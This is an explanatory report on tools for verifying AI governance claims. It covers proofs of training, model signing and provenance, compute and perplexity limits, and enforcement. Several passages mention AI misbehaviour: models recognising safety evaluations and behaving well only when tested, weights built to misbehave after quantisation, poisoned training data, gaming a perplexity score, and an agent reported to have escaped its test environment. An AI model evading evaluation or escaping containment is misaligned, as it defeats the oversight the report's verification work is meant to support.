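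Proofs of inference, which show that a trained model was run correctly, are getting faster. A 2024 system took almost 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly, or a little over two tokens a second. In their November 2026 review, Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on one H100. A proof of training would also have to cover how the gradients were calculated, and would have to do this for every update.

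Special chips for making proofs may help less than their makers hope. Xia and colleagues timed several systems and found that the slowest step depended on the system and the length of the text. In VeriLoRA, with a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, showing that values matched the developer's commitments took 26% of the proving time. A chip that did this step instantly would make the whole proof only about 1.35 times faster. Xia and colleagues also reviewed 20 accelerator designs, only three of which had been tried on machine learning.

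Xia and colleagues also found no purely hash-based system that could handle a large language model from start to finish. The systems they ran at that scale rely on elliptic curves, a family of methods that came under suspicion after the December 2026 discoveries. When they tried a hash-based commitment on one block of a model, the prover took a third less time, but the proof was about seven times as large.

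### A plan for proving frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that these costs come from trying to prove everything. Their plan combines replay with zero-knowledge proofs, and it would go like this for a large model:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the data, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. The auditor picks random items from the data. The developer performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the description.
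3. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. Taps on the cables between servers hash the traffic.
4. The auditor signs the finished record and only then reveals which steps to check.
5. The developer re-runs those steps and gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that randomly chosen numbers in them are correct and match the earlier hashes.

The taps address the input problem, since without them the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The plan therefore needs trustworthy equipment in the data centre as well as mathematics.

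The proof would follow the chip's actual rounding. Earlier systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. But Freivalds' shortcut doesn't work with rounding, because the two sides of his equation add the numbers in different orders. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead check 4,605 random entries of each matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰. Checking a sample also cuts the work of proving one step by a factor of more than 100,000.

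#### Where the single-digit overhead comes from

The paper puts the extra cost of training at about 2% to 10%. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million, making the chips give repeatable results would cost $1.6–8.2 million, and the hashing would cost $0.5–1.5 million. A typical set of proofs would add only about $326,000, because the auditor would ask for complete proofs of ten steps in a run of 100,000, along with thousands of smaller checks.

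A complete proof of one step would cost about $14,000 and take 1,024 chips seven hours. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training. The overhead is low mainly because only a sample of steps is proved in full, and a small sample can miss altered steps. If a developer had altered 1% of the steps, a random sample of ten would have less than a 10% chance of including one. The smaller checks would improve the odds, but each covers only one operation or a few layers. The paper's security analysis is based on 1,000 sampled steps, which would miss every altered step about four times in 100,000. Complete proofs of 1,000 steps would cost about $14 million, raising the overhead from single digits to about 14% of the training cost.

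The plan looks better for checking a limit on total computing, which is its most immediate use. If a developer secretly used twice as much data as declared, half of the steps would use undeclared data, so checking the inputs of seven random steps would expose the lie with 99% probability. Extra steps would show up as extra traffic at the taps, and a larger model would not match the published hash of the starting weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these proofs would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

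Some of these figures are better supported than others. The team measured the overhead of repeatable results, but only on eight chips and a model with 7 billion parameters, while Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 chips. In large runs that split calculations between the chips in a server, the present settings could add another 6% to 10% to the time per step. The team expects the real effect to be smaller, because chips can calculate while they wait for data, but hasn't tested this. The figures for hashing and for the proofs are partly estimates, and nobody has yet built the special circuits that would make the proofs.

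#### Thirteen open problems and 36 months

The paper estimates that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, which would be mid-2029. It lists thirteen problems that researchers would have to solve first or soon afterwards:

- Making proofs cheaper: find a shortcut for checking matrix products with rounding, reduce the number of equations for each multiplication, and prove backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients.
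- Getting repeatable results: write fast software for the attention part of the model that always adds in the same order, and describe the arithmetic of different makes of chip precisely enough to prove it.
- Watching the hardware: build an open tap that can keep up with the network, match the bytes on the cable to the numbers in the model, observe traffic inside each server, and tell hardware errors from cheating.
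- Covering other kinds of training: extend the method to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, to reinforcement learning, and to runs spread over several sites.
- Building a converter that turns ordinary training code into the description the proof requires.

Proving backpropagation is the riskiest of these, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Nobody has done it for a language model of even a million parameters with the arithmetic that AI chips use, and failure would mean redesigning the whole protocol. They give no timetable for the separate problems, so a reader cannot work out how they reached 36 months. They say the estimate depends on coordinated progress by cryptographers, chip engineers and AI developers, and it is best read as a target for a well-funded programme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published two months earlier,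 ranked cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms it examined.

The paper compares its 36-month timeline with six to ten years for special verification chips. But the longer figure includes certifying the chips and installing them throughout data centres, while the shorter one ends with a proof of concept. After that, a government would still have to test the system against opponents, agree on the taps with the other side and install them.

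The first version would also cover only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose this case because it is the simplest and because every later version of a model builds on its initial training. They acknowledge that mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important at the frontier. The first version could not, for example, check compliance with a treaty limit on reinforcement learning.

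### Hidden runs and unsafe models

Even a perfect proof would show only that a given training transcript produces a given model. It would not rule out other training runs or show that the model is safe.

A developer can begin a transcript after most of the training is done. It could train a model in secret for six months, enter the result as the "starting weights" and then give a valid proof of a short run from there. The verifier could prevent this by requiring random starting weights generated from an agreed seed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proof of where the starting weights came from to a later version of their system. Even with random starting weights, a developer could use a hidden model to write the training data. The new model could then learn from the hidden model's answers, and the computing behind those answers would not appear in the transcript.

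The developer might also have trained a separate model on other machines, and the proof for the declared model would still be valid. Shavit's chip sampling is meant to expose such runs, since the developer must provide a transcript to explain each hash that inspectors collect, but it works only for chips the inspectors know about.

Replay can also help account for a site's compute. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a finding by Kimpson and colleagues that a verifier who can re-run the declared work can use a site's power use to set a much tighter limit on hidden computing. Re-running a job shows the verifier how much electricity it needs, so the verifier no longer has to allow for a wide range of efficiencies. The limit still applies only to sites with a meter.

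A transcript can accurately record the training of a dangerous model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way for a developer to prove that a public filter flagged less than a certain share of the training data, but the proof is only as useful as the filter. A regulator who cares about the finished model could test it directly, and Liang and colleagues have designed a proof for this. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the model's score without revealing the weights. Because the proof doesn't cover training, the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the training run was.

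Liang and colleagues estimate that a test on 512 tokens would take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They timed the main parts of the calculation separately on artificial data and added up the results, so a complete proof of a real model may take longer. The auditor could choose questions that test whether the model refuses dangerous requests, but Liang and colleagues warn against treating a good score on those questions as a broader guarantee of safety.

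## Can cryptography show which model is which, and where it came from?

A safety test or a proof of training applies to one particular set of weights, so anyone who relies on the result also needs to know that the model in use has those weights. A hospital that buys an AI model, for example, may want to check three claims:

- The file it downloaded is the one that the developer released.
- The developer built the model from the data and earlier models that it declared.
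- If the hospital uses a cloud service instead, each answer comes from the model that a regulator approved.

Digital signatures work well for released model files. Evidence about what went into a model is much scarcer, and cloud customers mostly have to trust the provider.

### Signing the files

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition, recommends a single signature for the whole set, so that users don't have to check each file's signature separately. A developer can do this with Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software:

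1. The developer's software hashes every file and puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest.
2. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account, and receives a certificate that soon expires.
3. The software signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the signature in a public append-only log.
4. A user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

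The certificate expires quickly, so the developer has no long-lived key for a thief to steal. The log works much like Certificate Transparency, and developers who watch it can spot signatures that someone else has made in their name.

Sigstore was already popular for ordinary software, which makes model signing less dependent on enthusiasm for AI. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures in the 13 months after its release in 2021. The main package collections for Python, Java and JavaScript have adopted it. Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google's security team also tried automatic signing on Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that in this prototype, authors uploaded models as usual and the site signed them under the uploader's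 identity.

Users still have to know whose signature to expect. An impostor can open an account under a plausible name and use it to sign a model, and the signature will be valid. Browsers check website certificates automatically, but much of the software that runs AI models will load an unsigned file without warning the user.

A signature also doesn't show how a model behaves. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer may sign the poisoned model in good faith. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can add a test score to the signed statement, which stops others from altering the score, but users still have to trust that the developer reported it honestly. CoSAI's remedy is for users to stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied.

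### Compressed copies

People who run a model on their own computer often use a quantised copy, which needs much less memory because it stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. Someone other than the developer usually makes the copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The person who made the copy can sign it, but so could someone who had tampered with the model while quantising it.

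A careful user could quantise the signed weights again and see whether the result has the same hash as the quantised file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether this was possible for the 200 most-downloaded collections of GGUF files, a common format for quantised models. Two contained no weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything a checker would need. The GGUF format has no field for how the quantising software was compiled, which can affect the rounding, and only 19 of the models' description pages gave the software's version.

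This problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight quantised files from four of the collections. They could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files in the most common format from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on all the machines they tested and made the model only 0.06% worse at predicting text. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, had a similar problem with its software packages, and after a decade of work its developers can reproduce more than 96% of them.

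Until copies match exactly, users have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat can exploit. Liu and Tsai's statistical test could miss scattered changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million weights in a model with 7 billion. A carefully targeted change got past the test. Even an exact match would not protect users if someone had designed the original weights to misbehave only after quantisation, because a correctly made copy would misbehave too.

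### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so its users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The AI version lists a model's training data, the earlier model it builds on, the software and settings.

Most models lack even an informal list of what they were built from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. The people who uploaded the models named a base model for only 29.6% of them and training data for 7.1%, though some models may not have a base model.

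*AIBoMGen*, a January 2026 prototype platform from Ghent University, runs an engineer's training job and signs a record of it. Observing the training directly reduces the input problem. The record covers the data, the starting model, the settings, the finished model, and details of the software and hardware.

The Ghent researchers tested the platform on small training jobs in TensorFlow, a machine-learning toolkit, on a computer with a consumer graphics card. Making the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Recording a large model would take longer because its files are bigger. At one gigabyte per second, hashing the 810 gigabytes of weights in a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 14 minutes, which is negligible for a training run that lasts weeks.

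With AIBoMGen, a buyer has to trust the platform instead of the developer. The prototype signs every record with a single key, so a dishonest operator, or anyone who stole the key, could forge convincing records. The AIBoMGen paper suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. This arrangement might suit a hospital buying a small model to sort X-rays.

A leading AI company would find the platform much harder to use. The platform runs only approved training programs, so that engineers can't interfere with the record, but leading companies write their own programs. They would also have to hand their data and weights to an outsider. Other prototypes run the developer's code inside protected hardware, which gives engineers more freedom but requires buyers to trust the chip's manufacturer.

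The platform can show which data file it used, but not whether the engineer had the right to use it. It also can't detect poisoned data in a valid format.

### Which model gave this answer?

A cloud provider could save money by quietly replacing an expensive model with a smaller one or a more compressed copy. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that customers have no guarantee that the intended model produced an answer, and that large models are too big for them to re-run.

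Attestation could provide some evidence if the server's chip signed a hash of the weights as well as the software. The customer's computer would compare the hash with an approved list before sending a question. The hash should also cover the provider's standing instructions to the model and any filters, because the same weights can behave differently under different instructions. A stronger version would attach a certificate to every answer, linking that answer to the question and the weights.

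Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, studied what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered, using their documentation from May 2026. Of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of a model, 15 already relied on technology in commercial use, such as counting tokens or limiting how many requests a customer can make. The methods that could show a customer which model had answered were much less advanced:

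| Evidence | What the four providers offered | Ansari's estimate of the time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation that the model ran in protected hardware | Google and Amazon rent out protected machines, but none of the four offered attestation with its own model service | 2 to 3 years |
| A signed certificate for each answer | Nothing | 5 to 10 years |
| A zero-knowledge proof for each answer | Nothing | 5 to 10 years |

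Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning. The signatures let each company's systems recognise that reasoning when a customer's software sends it back, but they don't show outsiders which weights produced it.

Ansari attributes the lack of attestation to the providers' product decisions rather than to missing technology. Apple's experience supports this. Since 2024, iPhones have sent some AI requests to Apple's servers only after the servers attest that they are running software listed in a public log. Apple built the system mainly to protect privacy, but a similar check could cover a model's weights.

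The estimate for zero-knowledge proofs may be too cautious for medium-sized models, given the faster systems in Xia and colleagues' November review. The ratings are also one person's judgement. A second rater independently assessed seven of the 20 methods, agreed on five and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

Attestation is most useful against a provider that wants to cut costs without being caught. Ansari found none of the 20 methods adequate against a government that runs its own servers.

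### Spotting a copy without the developer's help

A company that has secretly copied a rival's model has no reason to sign an honest account of where the model came from. In July 2025, an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group compared how the spread of certain weights varied from layer to layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models, whereas unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, the group's analysis was soon taken offline, and no neutral party could re-run it.

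*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool for settling disputes over where a model came from. It samples weights from the same positions in two models and measures how similar they are. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy still closely resembles its parent. The tool needs 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes.

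In a test on published models, the tool found the correct parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons of unrelated ones. With so few comparisons, the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 3%. The tool can also estimate the proportions used in a merged model, which combines the weights of several others. For one such model, the creator had published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%.

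modelDNA can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because the two models have no weights in common. A copier can also rearrange the weights in ways that leave the answers unchanged. One of the tool's four measures is meant to withstand this, but researchers have defeated other fingerprints that seemed robust.

An investigator who can only send questions to a model needs a different approach. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way. Unrelated models often share the original's correct answers but are less likely to make the same odd mistakes. Stemma selects 40 such questions, asks each four times with the options in a different order each time, and counts how often the suspect model chooses the original's answer.

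Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. With the threshold set to allow false alarms for 1% of unrelated pairs, it identified 87.8% of the related ones, while four rival methods identified 7% to 19%. Much of this gap came from differences in how the models received their questions. When every model received plain text instead of a chat format, Stemma identified 89.8% of the related pairs and the best rival identified 81.6%.

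As with location checks, a 1% false-alarm rate is high when most of the models screened are unrelated to the developer's. If a developer screened 10,000 models, 100 of them derived from its own, Stemma would flag about 88 of those and 99 unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a match as the only basis for an accusation. They didn't test Stemma against anyone trying to evade it. Its questions come from a public exam, so a copier could train the model to answer them differently.

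A fingerprint is also a poor substitute for attestation. It is designed to recognise a model even after fine-tuning or compression, so a hospital could not tell from a match whether it was using the approved version or a modified one.

### Labels on AI-made content

Lawmakers also want people to be able to identify AI-made content. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-made text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The requirement took effect in August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, has a similar requirement for images, audio and video, which took effect on the same date and applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. From January 2027, the California act also requires large online platforms to show users the origin data they find in a file.

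One way to mark a file is to attach a signed statement of its origin and later edits, using an industry standard called C2PA. These statements are easily lost when a platform processes the file. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with such a statement to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had to open. The other way is to add a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels, sound or choice of words. A watermark can survive when the attached statement is lost, but heavy editing or paraphrasing may remove it.

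A valid label can also mislead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone could display an AI-made image on a good screen and photograph it with a C2PA camera, which would correctly sign the result as a photograph. Labels therefore help honest publishers show where their work came from, but the absence of an AI label is weak evidence that a person made something.

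### Putting model records on a blockchain

The case for a blockchain is strongest when several organisations work on a model and none trusts the others to keep the records. One company might train the model, another fine-tune it and a bank deploy it. If the bank's customers start getting bad answers, all three will want to know who changed what, without giving each other their data. IBM (2024) made this argument when it announced a project with the blockchain company Casper Labs.

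The product, Prove AI, launched in May 2024 on Casper's own blockchain and promised tamper-proof audit logs for AI training data. That October, *Prove AI Launches on the Hedera Network* (Adkins, 2024) announced that the company, by then also called Prove AI, would build the product exclusively on Hedera, a rival network. By November 2026, the company was describing the product as a tool for tracing the decisions and costs of AI agents, with no mention of blockchain. The company doesn't explain the change, and it may still use a blockchain without advertising it. But it evidently no longer considers blockchain a selling point, although customers still need to trace what an AI system did.

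An ordinary log could have met that need. Each of the three companies could sign its own entries, keep a copy of the log and regularly check that its latest hash matches the others' hashes. A blockchain adds a procedure for agreeing on the order of entries, which a currency needs to stop people from spending the same coin twice. A history of changes to a model rarely has that problem, and a timestamp can usually show which change came first.

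The input problem would also remain. If the fine-tuning company left out a data set, all three companies would keep the same incomplete record. Allen and colleagues, several of whom work for blockchain companies, stress that a blockchain record of a model's origins does not prove them. They add that a record attributing an answer to a model does not show that the model ever ran. Proving either would require other evidence, such as attestation or a zero-knowledge proof. They do see a use for blockchains in publishing the hashes of openly available models, so that users can recognise an unmodified copy. Sigstore's log already does much the same for signed models.

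Some designs bring back the trusted record keeper that a blockchain is supposed to replace. *Trustless Provenance Trees* (2026) examines registries in which users identify themselves to an operator, who makes the blockchain entries for them. Users depend on the operator to credit the right person, which the paper calls the "operator trust problem". The paper proposes a design in which no one gains by falsely claiming authorship. But that result depends on assumptions about incentives that may not hold for a government or a company trying to hide its use of a rival's model.

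*TRUST* (2026) proposes, among other things, a blockchain leaderboard for AI models, with scores that nobody can alter or "cherry-pick". The blockchain would prevent changes to recorded scores, but most cherry-picking happens before scores are submitted. A developer can privately test 20 versions of a model and submit only the best. The organisers could prevent this by requiring developers to register each version before testing it, which would make missing results obvious. Medical researchers already register clinical trials this way in ordinary public databases.

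*TRUST* also reports that its auditing method raised the reliability of open-source models from 45% to 72.4% by filtering out answers that were correct for the wrong reasons. That could be a valuable improvement, but it comes from checking the models' reasoning, and the auditors could publish their signed findings on an ordinary website.

No single operator can refuse an entry to a public blockchain or shut it down, an advantage that a shared log may lack. This could matter to a researcher whose government wants to suppress an audit. It matters much less to two rival governments that have agreed to exchange records, because each can keep its own copy and a blockchain can't force either one to keep making entries.

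## Which problems are beyond any verification tool?

A verification tool checks a claim about a particular chip, site or model. It can't show that there are no others, that a model that complies with the rules is safe, or that anyone will act when a check fails. A government could also use the tool to watch its own citizens or to control other countries' computers. Each of these problems has a partial remedy, which usually depends more on people and institutions than on better cryptography.

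### Proving that something does not exist

A government can prove that it has a powerful AI model by showing what the model can do, but to prove that it has no secret model, it would have to account for every place where one could be. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from July 2025, calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. It notes that the established way for a country to prove it has nuclear weapons is to detonate one. A country without any has no equivalent way to prove that it has none.

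A verifier can narrow the gap by matching a country's chips to declared work, as with the compute account of a single site, but even a small unaccounted share can matter. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and inspectors account for 97% of them. The other 30,000, at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, could together complete a 10^25 FLOP run in ten days.

The inspectors also need to confirm that the total is a million. Sales records from chip and memory manufacturers give an estimate, but it would be too low if there were a secret factory. Harack and colleagues point out that a country has limited money and engineers, so the more it uses on its known factories, the less it has for hidden ones. That puts a rough limit on secret production but doesn't rule it out.

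Beyond the supply records, a verifier has to rely on satellite images, spies and people who decide to talk. Suppose satellite analysts and auditors of supply records would each miss a secret site half the time, and its staff would keep quiet 70% of the time. If these chances are independent, all three sources would fail to reveal the site 17.5% of the time. A verifier who began with a 20% suspicion that a site existed and found nothing would lower that suspicion to about 4%. The real figure could be higher, because a government that plans the concealment carefully could defeat all three sources at once.

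An innocent government may still refuse inspections. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s partly because he feared that they would learn how his security forces protected him, and that foreign powers would use this information to attack him. Iraq failed to prove that it no longer had banned weapons, but American investigators found no stockpiles of them after the 2003 invasion.

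Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security. It is one reason the treaty banning biological weapons has no formal inspection system, since inspectors would have had to look into civilian biotechnology companies and their trade secrets. Similarly, an army that depends on AI chips will not want a rival to know where they all are. The trade-off disappears if a check reveals only whether a state is complying, or if the rival's spies already know everything else that an inspector would see.

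Some weapons are so large that verification tools don't matter. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century had no inspections because governments thought nobody could hide a fleet of battleships. The largest data centres are about as conspicuous. But Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, a verifier can't concentrate on the conspicuous sites.

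### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Lawmakers limit training compute, or require developers to report it, because they can't measure danger directly. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but the amount needed for a dangerous ability keeps changing. Suppose better algorithms halve it every year. An ability that takes 10^25 FLOP when a law comes into force would take 1.25 × 10^24 three years later, so a model with that ability could fall well under an unchanged threshold even if the verifier measured its compute perfectly.

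A legislature could let the regulator lower the threshold each year. The rule would then cover more models that are harmless, and inspectors would have to watch smaller sites. Developers also keep their best algorithms secret, so the regulator might not know how far to lower the threshold.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a yardstick that takes better algorithms into account. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. To calculate it, an evaluator looks at the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is

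−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and better predictions lower the loss. Pachocki expected models to gain "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree not to pass a common limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

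A regulator could check the arithmetic with a zero-knowledge proof of the model's score, like the one Liang and colleagues designed for tests of finished models. Almost none of the dispute that followed was about whether the arithmetic could be checked.

#### The perplexity dispute

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give a simple example of cheating in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could train a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give any token containing Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text would make the loss infinite. The model would get the worst possible score and appear far from any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are subtler versions. Larsen and colleagues think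 auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might have to train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes its loss per token look lower. For example, if two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, a model that splits the passage into 125 tokens scores 0.8, while one that splits it into 160 scores 0.63. Only the second would have crossed a limit of 0.7. An evaluator can fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of test texts.

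A more serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

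In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. He fitted a linear model to data on 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year on the capability index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models of this kind. This suggests that a limit would cut the speed of progress by about half at most. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 35% to 75% of the normal speed remaining, and Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models. Developers facing a limit would also put more effort into the later stages of training than they did in his data.

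Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the same point in his reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan and Pachocki work for competitors, and a limit could hurt one company more than the other, but Pachocki had himself acknowledged that the measure leaves out later training.

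Larsen and colleagues still support a limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry mainly that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. A company could then catch up very quickly if the limit ended or if it broke the limit. They would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, which is far harder to verify than a test score because an algorithm can be an idea in somebody's head.

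Perplexity would be a useful addition to a compute limit because it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a FLOP count ignores. But a regulator can't use it to predict which abilities will appear at a score of 0.68. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

### Verified answers to the wrong questions

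A regulator could test the finished model for dangerous behaviour instead of relying on these stand-ins. Cryptography can show that an approved test ran on the right weights and that nobody changed the score, but the regulator still has to decide how much a good score means.

If a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous questions an auditor asks, it could still answer up to about 0.3% of such questions, because a model with that failure rate would pass the test 5% of the time (0.997^1000). If users ask it a million similar questions a year, it might give 3,000 dangerous answers. This calculation assumes the auditor's questions resemble the users', but someone trying to misuse the model will search for wording that no auditor thought of.

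The model may also recognise the test. Pachocki expects the next models to be better at detecting when they are being evaluated or trained, and today's main ways of auditing their behaviour to become less reliable. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the emissions test, but a model might learn to recognise a safety test without anyone intending it. A proof would then accurately record good behaviour that the model shows only during tests.

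Better access can improve the tests. Harack explains that most outside evaluators can only ask a model questions and read its answers. In a recent demonstration, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without any of them seeing the others' data. Harack thinks evaluators could use the same approach now to examine training data and weights that developers won't hand over. They might find signs of a problem that doesn't show up in the model's answers, if they know what to look for.

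### Alarms without a response

If a check finds a violation, somebody needs the power, the staff and the will to do something about it. A simple calculation from game theory shows how much this matters. Suppose two states have an agreement, and each year there is a 90% chance that it will still matter the next year. Cheating gains a state *G* each year until the other side catches it. After that, the other side's response leaves it worse off by *L* each year than if it had kept its word. Cheating does not pay if the yearly chance of detection, *q*, satisfies

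*q* ≥ (0.1 × *G*) ÷ (0.9 × *L*)

If the gain *G* and the loss *L* are equal, an 11% chance of detection is enough, so even a rather poor verification system can deter cheating. If the response is weak and *L* is only a twelfth of *G*, the required chance of detection is 133%, which no tool can provide. A government in this position would do better to spend its next dollar on strengthening the response.

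BIS has the legal authority to enforce export controls on AI chips. Its budget was about $191 million in 2024, and the request for 2027 is $450 million. The 189 investigators needed to follow up one year's location alarms in the earlier example would cost about $47 million at $250,000 each, roughly a tenth of the request. That looks affordable, but Congress may grant less, and BIS also has to license and police other exports, from machine tools to aircraft parts. A larger budget also wouldn't give its officers the right to enter a data centre in Malaysia.

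Testing models before release raises a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal to require such tests, and concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has the staff and tools to keep up with every major release. Because there are only about five leading developers, the Institute thinks the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The proposal would also make developers liable for severe harm, which would help enforce their other duties. But the Institute notes that the proposal states liability only as a principle, so somebody still has to write a workable standard.

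Voluntary agreements have nobody to play this role. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the perplexity limit on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that their post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Two months earlier, six AI companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

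Companies sometimes restrain themselves. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever the disadvantage becomes too great. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that an industry racing for customers and investors should regulate itself, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. A September statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) calls for the companies to negotiate a framework that third parties can independently verify, but not as a substitute for government action.

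Outside verification would at least make it harder for a company to break its promise quietly. Browser makers showed with website certificates that a private rule can work without a law if an outsider can penalize violations. Large customers, insurers and cloud companies might penalize AI developers in the same way, though none of them has as much power over a leading developer as Chrome has over a certificate authority.

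### Which comes first, the treaty or the tools?

Harack argues that governments should start building verification tools now, before they have agreed on anything to verify. Without such tools, two governments that both prefer a limit may reject it because neither can tell whether the other is cheating. Harack and colleagues give the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states accepted only after negotiators had worked for decades to solve verification.

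The tools also take time to develop. Harack and colleagues judge that outsiders can't yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, which move around and which armies won't let rivals examine. If a disaster persuaded governments to agree on rules, they would not want to wait five years for the tools. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI development sooner or later, and warns that they will use a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one.

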